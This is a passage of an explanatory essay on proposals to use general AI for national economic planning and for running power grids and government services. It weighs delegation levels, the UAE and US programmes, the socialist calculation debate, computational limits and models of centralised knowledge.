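# General AI for Central Economic Planning and Critical Infrastructure Control: Governance and Failure Modes

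## What is being proposed, and how much would be handed over

General-purpose AI models can follow instructions to do many kinds of tasks. Some economists, governments and engineers now want to give them work that whole societies depend on, such as planning a national economy, carrying out government work, or helping to run power grids and industrial plants. These proposals differ greatly in how much control people would hand over.

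### Plans and prices

Central planning means deciding from one centre what an economy produces and who receives it. The Soviet Union did this through Gosplan, a state agency that set factories' output targets and allocated their materials. Planners saw early on that computers might help. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts how Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, which alarmed Washington enough for the CIA to create a task force. According to APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), Chile tried something similar in the early 1970s. Its government planned to manage the economy from a control room in Santiago, using computers to bring together information on factories, raw materials and production plans, but Pinochet's coup ended the experiment.

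A market economy has no such centre, and prices coordinate much of its activity. If frost ruins a coffee crop, the price of coffee rises and people drink less of it, though most of them never hear about the frost. In *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, the economics blog Streetwise Professor explains that buyers reveal their preferences by how much they buy at a given price, sellers reveal something about their costs, and the market price summarises both. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planner could copy this by announcing prices, watching which goods ran short or piled up, and adjusting the prices until supply matched demand. Lange later described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Friedrich Hayek replied that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people and cannot all reach one mind, an objection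 now known as the knowledge problem. Economists call the dispute the socialist calculation debate.

### Infrastructure and the machines that already run it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers a society, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. These systems depend on one another. Water pumps and phone masts need electricity, and the crews who repair power lines need phones.

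Industrial control systems, also called "operational technology", are the computers, sensors and switches that run physical equipment. The basic unit is a loop. In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level, a controller compares it with a target and opens or closes a valve, and the sensor measures again. People choose the target and rarely touch the valve. Power grids work this way too. *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in the United States, notes that many parts of the grid respond to disturbances without immediate human intervention, diverting power around a problem or triggering protective devices when current surges.

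Optimisers sit above the loops. In much of the United States, a regional grid operator runs an auction in which power plants offer electricity and buyers bid for it, by location and by the hour, sometimes in steps as short as five minutes. A program then computes the dispatch, the instructions for how much each plant should produce. It searches over yes-or-no choices (start this plant or leave it off) and quantities (how many megawatts) for the combination that scores best without breaking any physical limit. People wrote the scoring formula, which is called the program's objective function. Streetwise Professor, which is critical of planning, concedes that this arrangement resembles the market socialism of Lange and Lerner in crucial ways.

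A dispatch program only dispatches, while a general-purpose model takes instructions in ordinary language and can do many kinds of work. A model that is given tools and allowed to take many steps toward a goal is called an AI agent. An agent in a control room could read a weather warning, run the dispatch program, draft a switching order and email a power plant. Some newer systems are broader than a dispatch program but narrower than a general-purpose model. NLR describes "foundation models" for the grid, which are large models trained on varied data to support many tasks, from forecasting to spotting faulty equipment, all within energy systems.

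Power grids already use machines that act without human approval. A protective relay, for example, cuts off a line in a fraction of a second. Giving that freedom to a general AI system would be new. Engineers can list in advance every action a relay may take, but no one can do this for an agent with broad access to tools.

### Four levels of delegation

How much a proposal hands over depends on what the AI may do before a person has to act. Four levels cover most cases.

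| Level | On a power grid | In an economy |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | The AI warns that a line will overload by evening and suggests remedies. The operator picks one, or none. | The AI forecasts a steel shortage. A ministry decides whether to respond. |
| Proposing for approval | The AI drafts the exact switching order. Nothing moves until the operator confirms. | The AI drafts a steel allocation. Officials sign it or send it back. |
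| Acting within limits | The AI reroutes power itself, inside bounds that engineers set. | The AI allots steel itself, under rules and a budget from the legislature. |
| Setting the aims | The AI decides how much blackout risk is worth accepting to save money. | The AI decides whether housing matters more than defence. |

The difference between a system that needs approval and one that acts alone depends on how long the operator has to review each proposal. An operator who gets three seconds for each one approves in name only. The last level differs in kind from the rest because people no longer control the objective function, as they do at every earlier level, however little they do day to day. One programme often operates at several levels at once, so a single label for a national scheme is misleading.

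### Sandbu's planned economy

In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, who writes on European economics for the Financial Times, argued that AI might bring back the planned economy. INDEP, a network of people interested in democratic planning, reprints part of his article in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) and introduces it as showing that AI makes a socialist economy possible. Sandbu is more careful, writing that if AI fulfils even a portion of its promises, it "could serve as the handmaid of the socialist planned economy". His boldest claim, which Streetwise Professor quotes to attack it, is that AI offers "the promise of transcending price information altogether" by predicting what people want and what things cost to make.

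The proposal would hand AI the work that prices now do, which is deciding who makes each good and who gets it. An economy needs far too many of these decisions for officials to approve each one, so the AI would at least have to act on its own within limits. The word "handmaid" suggests that people would still choose the political project and the AI would serve it.

The aims would probably not stay entirely under human control. APG, a Dutch pension investor, asks who would decide which new ideas get a trial and which failed experiments deserve a second chance. Today millions of companies, investors and consumers make these decisions separately. A planner that funds one untried product and refuses another is making some of the choices about what the economy is for, whatever its instructions. Sandbu's case is also still a newspaper argument, with no budget or institution behind it.

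### The UAE's government agents

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He described models that run a series of actions without human intervention. He also said the government would judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the new standards, which gives them a reason to hand over more. A review in May, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, repeated that the agents would execute tasks and make decisions independently.

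Taken literally, this means AI would act within limits across half of a government. But neither announcement specifies how to measure that half. Sectors, services and operations are different units, and a government could automate half its transactions by automating a few simple, frequent ones.

The government later added detail to the plan and softened its language. An August workshop for more than 100 federal officials adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables" and began sorting tasks into classes, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In November the Cabinet approved a strategy and a shared technical platform called FedAI, and the government named 17 AI partners. According to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026), the strategy's targets include training 80,000 federal employees and at least halving the time needed to complete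 government operations and to develop strategies.

A federal decree-law in December gave the clearest statement of what stays with people. Al Amir (2026) reports in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* that federal bodies may now use AI in making decisions without a separate amendment to each statute. Where a law leaves a choice to an official's judgement, known as a discretionary power, AI may only analyse and recommend. For example, an agent could renew a licence when the papers are complete, but an official would still judge whether an applicant is a suitable person to hold one. Using AI does not transfer a body's legal powers. People must be told if AI played a substantive role in a decision with legal consequences for them, and they keep their rights to object and to seek review.

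It is less clear how much human checking the law requires. Al Amir reports that oversight must be proportionate to the risks and to the system's autonomy, which would let low-risk decisions go through without a person reviewing each one. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports a stricter requirement that AI-generated decisions, recommendations and procedures have human review. On the stricter reading, AI in much of the programme could only propose decisions for approval, while the looser reading would still let it act within limits on routine decisions. The general regulations, which the Cabinet has yet to issue, will probably settle the question.

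None of this is economic planning, though the UAE is building some of the tools a planner would use. The agents do not tell factories what to make, and firms and households still trade at market prices. The programme's strategic track, which covers strategy, foresight and policy, comes closest to planning, and Sheikh Mohammed said in May that AI already helps to design programmes and policies. At its April meeting, the Cabinet also approved a data-sharing policy that links federal bodies, local bodies and the private sector. The policy is meant to improve public services, but a planner would want similar data links.

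### The Genesis Mission's grid tools

The Genesis Mission is a U.S. Department of Energy programme, launched in November 2025, that applies AI to science, energy and national security. The department's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) sets the goal of making grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving electricity cost and reliability by up to 10 percent. The goal covers planning, operations, security and interconnection (connecting new plants and large customers to the grid).

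The work is at an early stage. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy selected its first 278 projects across all fields, but its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) warns that selection is not a commitment to provide funding. One team, led by Arizona State University, plans an AI that would advise grid operators by assessing stresses on the grid, such as extreme weather or a change in demand, and offering solutions, according to KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026).

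A larger project serves grid planners more than control-room operators. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year, $14.2 million effort to build a foundation model that simulates what happens when new loads join the grid. The target is a billion scenarios in 24 hours. Brookhaven's *From Vision to Reality* reports that researchers have already validated a related model on the layout of a real transmission grid, and that the project's leader is using the technology to speed up the connection of AI data centres. A model like this ranks possible futures but does not operate grid equipment.

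The agents at NLR go a step further. (The laboratory calls its AI "super intelligence", a label that here includes image recognition and fast approximations of physics simulations.) A user can ask for a grid study in conversation, and the agent helps to choose assumptions, prepare the inputs, run the simulation, check the results and write a summary. Human experts review the assumptions, validate the outputs and approve any decision. This is proposing for approval, and the expert approves a study rather than a live command. But the laboratory also lists "predictive online control" as something generative AI could bring to grid operations. If that means a model would send commands to equipment, the model would be acting within limits.

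The U.S. Department of Energy is already asking for more than that in factories. In a funding call, it seeks AI methods for "real-time process control and dispatch of energy resources or feedstocks" in heavy industry, and names water supply and wastewater treatment among the relevant technologies. The call also includes decision support with a human in the loop, so it covers at least two levels of delegation.

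For now, the grid tools take over analysis while people still operate the grid. The promised speed will put pressure on that arrangement. At 100 times the pace, a ten-day study would take under two and a half hours, and expert review would become the slowest step. Experts would then have to check the results less thoroughly or lose much of the time saved.

### The argument for a handover

Few advocates list everything that would have to be true for a general-purpose AI to run an economy or a power grid well. The full case seems to require seven premises.

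1. A computer can work out the plan, in the time available.
2. The planner can obtain the facts that the plan depends on.
3. The parts of the system, whether firms, power plants or other AI agents, will cooperate with the plan.
4. People can agree on the aims, and can write them down as something a machine can pursue.
5. Operators can contain errors before they spread.
6. People can take control back when they need to.
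7. An identifiable person or body answers for the result.

An AI that only advises needs much less than this. The operator can ignore it if its facts are wrong, and is still responsible for the outcome. The last three premises begin to matter when the system acts on its own, and the fourth would be very hard to satisfy if the system set its own aims.

For an economy, the facts and the aims matter most. Much of what a planner would need to know is what people want and what firms could do, which no instrument measures. People also disagree about what an economy should achieve, and a single plan has to settle disputes that a market leaves to millions of separate purchases. Cooperation matters almost as much, because a factory that gains by misreporting its capacity can spoil an otherwise correct plan. Computing the plan may also be difficult, given the number of goods involved.

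An AI running a power grid would have a better starting point than one planning an economy. Grid operators already compute a plan every few minutes, sensors supply many of the facts, and people broadly agree that the main aim is reliable power at low cost (though not on who should lose power first in a shortage). Containing errors and taking back control matter most on a grid, because a fault can spread faster than a person can read an alarm. A bad economic plan usually does its damage over months, which leaves time to notice, but by then factories may have closed and the officials who knew how to run the old system may have left. Accountability matters about equally in both, since a household without power and a firm without steel each need someone who can explain the decision and correct it.

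## Whether a national plan can be computed

Suppose a planner had every fact it needed: what each factory can make, what inputs each product requires, and how much of everything people should receive. A computer would still have to turn those facts into a plan before they went out of date. A general-purpose AI would need to do the same calculation as any other planner, and would probably use a specialised program to do it.

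Getting the facts is a separate problem from doing the arithmetic, and in practice it has often taken more work. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post on Soviet economic modelling, quotes a researcher who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% modelling. Hayek's objection is also about getting the facts, so he could be right even if the arithmetic were easy.

### Mises's argument and Lange's reply

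In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that rational economic calculation is impossible in a socialist economy. His argument concerns capital goods, the machines and materials used to make other things. It has three premises.

1. Producers can make most things in several ways, and to choose sensibly they must compare the costs in a common unit.
2. For capital goods that unit is a money price, which arises only when separate owners buy and sell.
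3. Under common ownership, nobody buys or sells capital goods.

Mises concluded that planners could not tell an economical method from a wasteful one. They might know that one bridge design needs 400 tonnes of steel, and that another needs 150 tonnes of steel and 2,000 tonnes of concrete, but they still could not tell which design uses resources that are less valuable to society.

Lange agreed that planners need prices but rejected the second premise. He reasoned that a factory manager only has to know the terms on which one input can replace another, and that a planning board can publish those terms as a list of prices. The board can then use shortages and surpluses to see which prices to correct, so he concluded that public ownership is compatible with rational calculation.

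His reply is about speed. Each round of trial and error happens in the real economy, so factories run short of materials while the board looks for the right prices. A planner with a computer could hope to simulate the rounds first.

### Making a plan add up

A plan has to be consistent before it can be good. Steel mills need energy and power stations need steel, so a planner cannot set one target without the other. The economist Wassily Leontief described this circle in one equation:

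x = Ax + d

Here x is gross output, how much the economy makes of each good in total. The table A lists how much of each good goes into one unit of every other good, and d is final demand, the output left for households and other final users. Total output must therefore cover both what industry uses up and final demand.

Take an economy with two goods. One unit of energy uses 0.1 units of energy and 0.2 of steel, while one unit of steel uses 0.4 of energy and 0.1 of steel. If final users need 70 units of energy and 25 of steel, then:

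energy = 0.1 × energy + 0.4 × steel + 70

steel = 0.2 × energy + 0.1 × steel + 25

The solution is 100 units of energy and 50 of steel. Of the 100 units of energy, power stations use 10 and steel mills use 20, which leaves 70. Of the 50 units of steel, power stations use 20 and mills use 5, which leaves 25.

A computer can also reach this answer by repeated addition. It starts with final demand, adds the inputs needed to make that, then adds the inputs needed to make those inputs, and so on.

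| What the total includes | Energy | Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Final demand only | 70 | 25 |
| Inputs for final demand | 87 | 41.5 |
| Inputs for those inputs | 95.3 | 46.6 |
| One more round | 98.2 | 48.7 |
| All further rounds | 100 | 50 |

The additions shrink because this economy makes more than it uses up. If producing a unit of energy took more than a unit of energy, including the energy used to make the steel required, the additions would grow forever and no plan could meet the demand.

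### Choosing the best plan

Leontief's equation allows only one way to produce each good and takes final demand as fixed, which leaves planners nothing to choose. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a method for choosing among possible plans, now called linear programming. It finds the plan that scores highest on an objective function within a set of limits. "Linear" means that everything scales in proportion, so making twice as much steel takes twice as much energy.

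Suppose the power stations in the example can make at most 100 units of energy and the mills at most 50 of steel. Suppose also that planners award one point for each unit of either good that reaches final users. Under the best plan, the power stations and mills run at full capacity and final users receive 70 units of energy and 25 of steel, for 95 points.

The calculation also gives each limited resource a shadow price, which is how much the best achievable score would rise if one more unit of that resource were available. With one more unit of energy capacity, the power stations would use 0.1 units of energy and 0.2 of steel to produce the extra unit. Final users would get 0.9 more energy and 0.2 less steel, a gain of 0.7 points. One more unit of steel capacity would give them 0.9 more steel and 0.4 less energy, a gain of 0.5. If both kinds of capacity cost the same to build, the planner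 should build power stations. A limit that the plan never reaches has a shadow price of zero, because raising it would not improve the score.

Shadow prices seem to me the best answer to Mises's second premise.

Shadow prices express the value of every machine and material in a common unit without anyone having to trade. But they depend on how many points planners assign to each final good. If planners decide that steel is worth two points, the shadow price of energy capacity falls to 0.5 and that of steel capacity rises to 1.4. Someone must therefore value the final goods before a computer can calculate the shadow prices.

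Kantorovich had a way around this, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes in his essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). Planners would fix the proportions of the goods they wanted, say three nappies for every towel, and the computer would work out how to produce as much as possible in those proportions. Shalizi points out that choosing the proportions is no easier.

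### Twelve million products

The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products, according to a count Shalizi takes from the economist Alec Nove. In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued that modern computers could plan such an economy in detail. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes their proposal as planning in physical units, with input-output tables, labour accounting and repeated balancing.

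There is a strong case that a computer could balance a national plan. A full table for 12 million products would have 144 trillion entries, but nearly all of them would be zero because each product uses few others directly. If each product had 200 direct inputs, the computer would need only 2.4 billion entries. Thirty rounds of calculation would take 72 billion multiplications, which a good desktop computer can do in minutes. Ten times as many products would take about ten times as long. In a small test of this kind, Fernández Salguero ran ninety rounds for 2,600 sectors in under a hundredth of a second.

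Shalizi's objection concerns a harder calculation, finding the best plan. For the fastest methods he knew of, the guaranteed number of steps grew in proportion to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m the number of limits, and ε the error that the planner will tolerate. If m grows along with n, this is roughly n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

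In 2012, good commercial software could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes it takes one second. But a plan has to treat a winter coat in Smolensk and one in Moscow as different goods, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With only a thousand locations, the problem would have 12 billion variables and take about a thousand years to solve, because solving time grows much faster than the number of variables. Distinguishing goods by when people need them would multiply the variables again.

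The two sides reach different answers partly because they are solving different problems. Cockshott and Cottrell's balancing calculates what an economy must make to meet a given list of demands. This produces a consistent plan, which is much easier to compute than the best plan across every possible list and every production method.

Shalizi considers several ways to make the harder job manageable:

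- **Accepting a rougher answer.** This saves little, because the tolerated error enters his formula only through a logarithm.
- **Splitting the economy into independent parts.** No clean split exists, since every industry draws on the same limited supply of labour.
- **Splitting it anyway and ignoring the connections.** This works, but each part then behaves much like a firm, and the mismatches between them look much like a market's.

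The estimate of a thousand years depends heavily on the exponent. If the steps grew as n^2.5, the same plan would take about a year. Since 2012, theorists have found methods with exponents below 2.5, but these are too cumbersome for everyday software. Other methods make many quick passes through the data, and they can save a lot of time if a rougher answer is acceptable. The formula also gives an upper limit for the worst case, and real economies may be easier to plan.

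### Indivisible choices and market prices

Linear programming assumes that a planner can carry out any fraction of an activity. But an airline cannot fly half a plane from Moscow to Novosibirsk, and a flight costs almost as much with ten passengers as with a hundred. Steel mills, assembly lines and software also have large fixed costs, so the planner must decide whether to have each of them at all. With forty possible factories, there are about a trillion combinations to choose from.

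No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. The theory improved slightly in October 2026, when OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns a standard puzzle about whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the time needed now grows as 2 raised to a power slightly smaller than the number of variables. With a million variables, that power could still be in the hundreds of thousands.

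Many practical problems are much easier to solve than the worst case. Electricity dispatch includes thousands of yes-or-no choices, but operators solve it daily by accepting a plan close to the best one. It is unknown whether this approach would work as well for a whole economy.

Setting prices instead of quantities does not avoid the computing problem. Shalizi notes that, as far as anyone knew, finding the optimal prices is as hard as finding the optimal plan, so a computerised version of Lange's scheme would face the same difficulty. Real markets cannot find those prices quickly either, which weakens the usual contrast between markets and planning. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell showing that people trading in pairs can get close to a set of equilibrium prices faster than any known central method, though the outcome depends on who trades first. Fixed costs cause problems for markets too,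 often by creating monopolies.

To compete with a market, a planner therefore needs a plan that is better than the market's imperfect result, but not a perfect one. None of these formulas measures how hard it is to find such a plan.

### The new linear programming algorithm

In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding one of these algorithms one of the two big open problems in optimisation. Earlier methods ran in "weakly polynomial" time, meaning the limit on their number of steps depended partly on how many digits the data contained. A plan with ten-digit figures could need more steps than the same plan with three-digit figures. The new algorithm's limit depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

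This result removes a theoretical worry that was never the main obstacle to planning, because factory reports are rarely accurate to ten digits. A polynomial running time can grow as n² or as n^50, so a polynomial bound does not guarantee that a plan with 12 billion variables can be computed in time. The result also does not extend to indivisible choices.

Working software does not depend on such guarantees either. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the space of possible plans. In a talk abstract from March, *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, Huiberts (2026) wrote that the method is much faster than theory can explain.

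Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI also disproved the conjecture that a reasonably short path always connects any two corners, so the textbook simplex method can't be guaranteed to run fast. But the smallest counterexample has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to Huiberts, and no economy has anywhere near that many products. Huiberts also notes that real simplex software uses tricks that the textbook version leaves out.

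### OGAS and Cybersyn

Neither of the best-known attempts at computerised planning tested these calculations. Glushkov's Soviet network, OGAS, was supposed to gather production data through a hierarchy of computer centres and use it to draw up and adjust the national plan. In Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, the subject of Shalizi's essay, a rival works out that the best available machine would need about a hundred million years to run Glushkov's scheme. That figure is fictional, and OGAS failed for political reasons before anyone could check it. The Soviet leadership declined to fund the full network in 1970, while the finance ministry and the statistical administration fought over who would control it. Individual ministries built separate systems instead.

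Chile's Cybersyn project had a more modest computing task. Factories sent in production figures in near real time, and software checked them for unusual readings. Managers handled most problems locally and referred the rest to a higher level. Because the system only alerted people, who then made the decisions, it didn't need to compute anything close to a full optimal plan. It had political, organisational and material difficulties even before the 1973 coup.

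### A simulated planner against simulated markets

In June 2026 Fernández Salguero compared a central planner, a market and a "meta-market" in a simulated economy with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner's demand figures have an average error of about 3%. It solves Leontief's equation, applies capacity limits, and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms respond to expected profits while prices adjust over ten rounds. The meta-market adds smoother prices and more hedging, which the program treats as extra supply.

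A separate part of the program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, so lower scores are better. It repeats the scoring with different weights because people disagree about what matters most.

| Simulated worlds | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training worlds | 0.1018 | 0.3072 | 0.2679 |
| 5 holdout worlds | 0.1100 | 0.3127 | 0.2697 |
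| 100 additional worlds | 0.1332 | 0.3326 | 0.2870 |

The planner outperformed the meta-market in every world tested. It also did so when a search program looked for conditions that would make it do worse, although that search took only eighteen steps in each of five types of world. The closest case was a supply shortage, where the planner's loss reached 96% of the meta-market's under one set of weights.

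Fernández Salguero nevertheless argues that the results do not show planning to be superior, because the simulation favours the planner in several ways. The most damaging is that many sectors have no firms, because the program assigns 140 firms to 150 sectors at random. In a typical world, 61 sectors get none, and new firms cannot enter however high the price goes. The planner, by contrast, sets a production target for every sector. Running more worlds cannot fix this, since each one has the same flaw.

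The planner and the firms also face different production rules, since the planner uses the input-output table and firms never have to buy inputs through it. The scoring compares the planner's gross output with final demand, as if industry used none of that output as inputs. In the two-good economy above, this would count 100 units of energy as available to final users when only 70 are.

Other design choices also help the planner. The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so the planner cannot lose points for, say, rationing food unfairly. The planner also has a rule that protects essential goods, which the scoring rewards, while the market has no reserves or emergency purchasing. These differences probably explain much of the result in a simulated fuel crisis, where the planner left about 8% of essential demand unmet and the market left 78%. The holdout worlds are a weak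 check because four of the five types also appear in training.

The planner's information is the hardest advantage to remove. It sees demand with some error, but it receives the true input-output table, every sector's capacity and quality requirements, and an average of the local information that is supposed to be hidden from it. A fairer test would spread those facts among households, firms and regional offices, and make the planner collect them through reports that arrive late, contain mistakes or are deliberately false.

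## Whether a planner can learn what it needs to know

A real planner, unlike the one in Fernández Salguero's simulation, would have to get its facts from the people who have them. Hayek thought much of what those people know would never reach the planner.

### Hayek's argument

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that no single mind has all the information needed to work out the best use of resources. Hayek accepted that if one did, the problem would be one of pure logic. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise travel half empty. The shipper's knowledge of which ships have space at a particular port in a particular week is valuable, but it would be out of date by the time anyone put it in a report.

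A planner would also have to work from statistics, which group together things that differ in location or quality. A table might show 500 tonnes of sheet steel when 300 are too thick for the car factory and the other 200 are a week away by rail. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn from prices what he needs to know about the rest of the economy.

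The economist Don Lavoie named this the knowledge problem in 1985, according to Econlib's *Don Lavoie on the Continuing Relevance of the Knowledge Problem*. It combines four claims:

1. The facts are dispersed. Millions of people each know a few of them, and what they know is incomplete and often contradictory.
2. Some of the facts are tacit, meaning that people use them but cannot fully put them into words or data. Hayek's essay speaks only of knowledge that cannot enter into statistics, and later writers took the idea of tacit knowledge from Michael Polanyi.
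3. The facts change quickly, so a plan can be out of date before it is finished.
4. Some facts exist only because people trade. The 1945 essay barely makes this claim, but Hayek later described competition as a "discovery procedure", as Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and Machines*, point out.

Hayek's objection to planning concerns what information a planner could obtain in practice, and it does not prove that planning is impossible. He wrote that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same result as the market. Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, thinks that neither Mises nor Hayek gave a clear enough reason why planning could never work. Better technology could therefore weaken the argument.

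### The case that AI weakens it

The economist Daron Acemoglu once asked whether Hayek would be happy with central planning if planners' computing power "improved tremendously" (quoted in Robson and Tosi, *AI and Political Economy*). In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu explained why the answer might be yes. Generative AI can absorb, organise and interpret data on a massive scale, so a planner might be able to do what markets now do.

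Acemoglu rejects this argument as a superficial critique of Hayek. He worries about the power that planning would give a central authority, and he points out that Hayek cared about how an economy creates information as well as how it uses it. He takes a different challenge more seriously. If a few companies build the models from which most people get their information, a market economy could itself become centralised, because many buyers and sellers would consult the same model before making their own decisions.

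Sandbu is more optimistic about planning. According to Streetwise Professor, he argues that AI could do better than prices, and his evidence is that algorithms already guess what people want from their online behaviour. In the extract that INDEP reprints, he calls the planned economy a dream that was "never remotely realistic — until now".

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most detailed version of the case in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI shifts control toward the centre by turning local knowledge into something people can copy and send, and by letting a headquarters process far more of it.

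### Dispersed and fast-changing facts

Retail chains offer good evidence that a centre can collect dispersed facts without general-purpose AI. From 1987 Walmart linked all its stores to headquarters by satellite, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount, and by 1991 a computer system was generating each store's restocking orders. Central managers decided what each store would carry. Mrs. Fields Cookies went further in the 1980s, with a program that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

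Hayek's point about statistics is therefore weaker today. He assumed that the centre would receive totals, but a modern system can keep every till receipt. A general-purpose model can also read records that don't fit into a table, such as maintenance logs, emails and photographs of a warehouse. A planner could find out which sheets of steel are too thick and where the rest are.

This does not help with facts that nobody has recorded. Martinelli gives the example of Sarah, who needs a car to get to work. Her uncle, the local mechanic, would give her a discount, and that affects which car makes sense for her. No official would think to put that on a form, because nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter. A planner could use a general-purpose model to question Sarah and millions of other people, which is probably the biggest change since Hayek's time. But Sarah would still have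 to think of mentioning her uncle, and she might have reasons not to.

The economist Craig Pirrong, who writes the blog Streetwise Professor, makes a similar point about firms. Employees know a lot that their employers do not, and firms use accounting systems and pay schemes to draw some of it out. He doubts that AI could easily gather such knowledge across a whole economy when firms struggle to learn what their own staff know.

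A planner also has to react quickly. Hayek thought that national totals look steady only because people constantly make small adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver. Pirrong argues that AI cannot keep up with these changes because it is tied to its training data. This is only partly right, because a model can read this morning's stock levels without being retrained. Its training matters more when something unusual happens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machine learning can fail in rare situations with little past data, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods. AI would probably help a planner less in a crisis than in an ordinary week, even though shortages make a good plan more valuable then.

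### Tacit knowledge

A machinist may notice from a slight change in production that something is going wrong, without being able to explain how she knows. Older software could not use this kind of skill because a programmer had to write down the rule, but machine learning can pick up the pattern from examples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to systems that learn from driving records, transcripts and recordings of where experts look while they work. If a factory recorded the machinist and her machine for long enough, a model might learn to detect the same problems.

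AI therefore weakens the claim about tacit knowledge for any skill that leaves enough of a record. But knowing how to run the machine matters less to a planner than knowing what the factory could produce if it changed its methods, which the staff themselves often do not know until they try. Pirrong notes that people learn the real effects of a technical innovation by using it, and that much of what they learn stays in their heads.

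The AI company Thinking Machines agrees with Hayek on this point. In a Wall Street Journal report that DBx (2026) quotes, it describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting" and held privately by those who acquired it through work. The company argues that this is why central planning fails, and that a centralised intelligence would face the same challenge.

### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

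Brynjolfsson and Hitzig study what should happen to control if AI does make local knowledge transferable. They model a small organisation, such as a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager can put effort into things that no contract can fully specify, like learning what the neighbourhood wants to eat. The managers and headquarters later divide the proceeds, and each party's share depends partly on what it could have earned without the others. A manager who owns her oven has something to fall back on if negotiations with headquarters fail, so she has more reason to make the effort.

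Suppose first that a manager cannot pass her knowledge on to anyone else. Each oven is useless without the knowledge that goes with it, so giving headquarters ownership of both would take away the managers' fallback and gain nothing. Local ownership therefore gives the higher surplus, meaning the value the cafés produce minus the cost of everyone's effort. Hayek reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argued that the person on the spot can put her knowledge to prompt use, whereas in the model ownership gives her more reason to acquire it.

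Now suppose AI can copy the knowledge to headquarters. The answer then depends on two quantities:

- **Coordination gain** is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. A gain of 1 means that joint direction adds nothing.
- **Local autonomy** is the share of her effort's value that the manager could get without headquarters, from 0 to 1.

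Central ownership gives the higher surplus whenever

coordination gain > 1 + 3 × local autonomy

The 3 comes from how the parties divide the proceeds. Under the model's bargaining rule, what a manager could earn alone has a weight of one half, which is three times the one-sixth weight on what she could earn with headquarters but without the other manager.

Suppose some extra effort is worth £60 when the manager works with headquarters and her own café. With local autonomy of 0.2, it would be worth £12 if she worked alone. Under local ownership, her reward from these two possibilities is a sixth of £60 plus half of £12, or £16. Under central ownership she loses the £6 from her fallback, but the coordination gain multiplies the remaining £10. Her reward is then higher if the gain is above 1.6. With local autonomy of 0.5, her reward under local ownership is £25 and the threshold rises to 2.5.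 (Her reward from all three parties working together is the same under both kinds of ownership, so it drops out.)

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be better even below the threshold.

A second version of the model limits how many cafés headquarters can keep track of. With 100 similar cafés and local autonomy of 0.2, a headquarters that can keep track of only 50 needs a coordination gain of about 2.4. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, the required gain falls to about 1.2.

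Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find some support for this in the growth of large firms. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40% today. But chains also grew because they could buy more cheaply, and most of the rise came before modern AI.

### Moving knowledge the other way

Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the paper, that the same technology could move knowledge out of headquarters. He notes that in many franchises the head office has the tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, while a manual already sets out much of the local work. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

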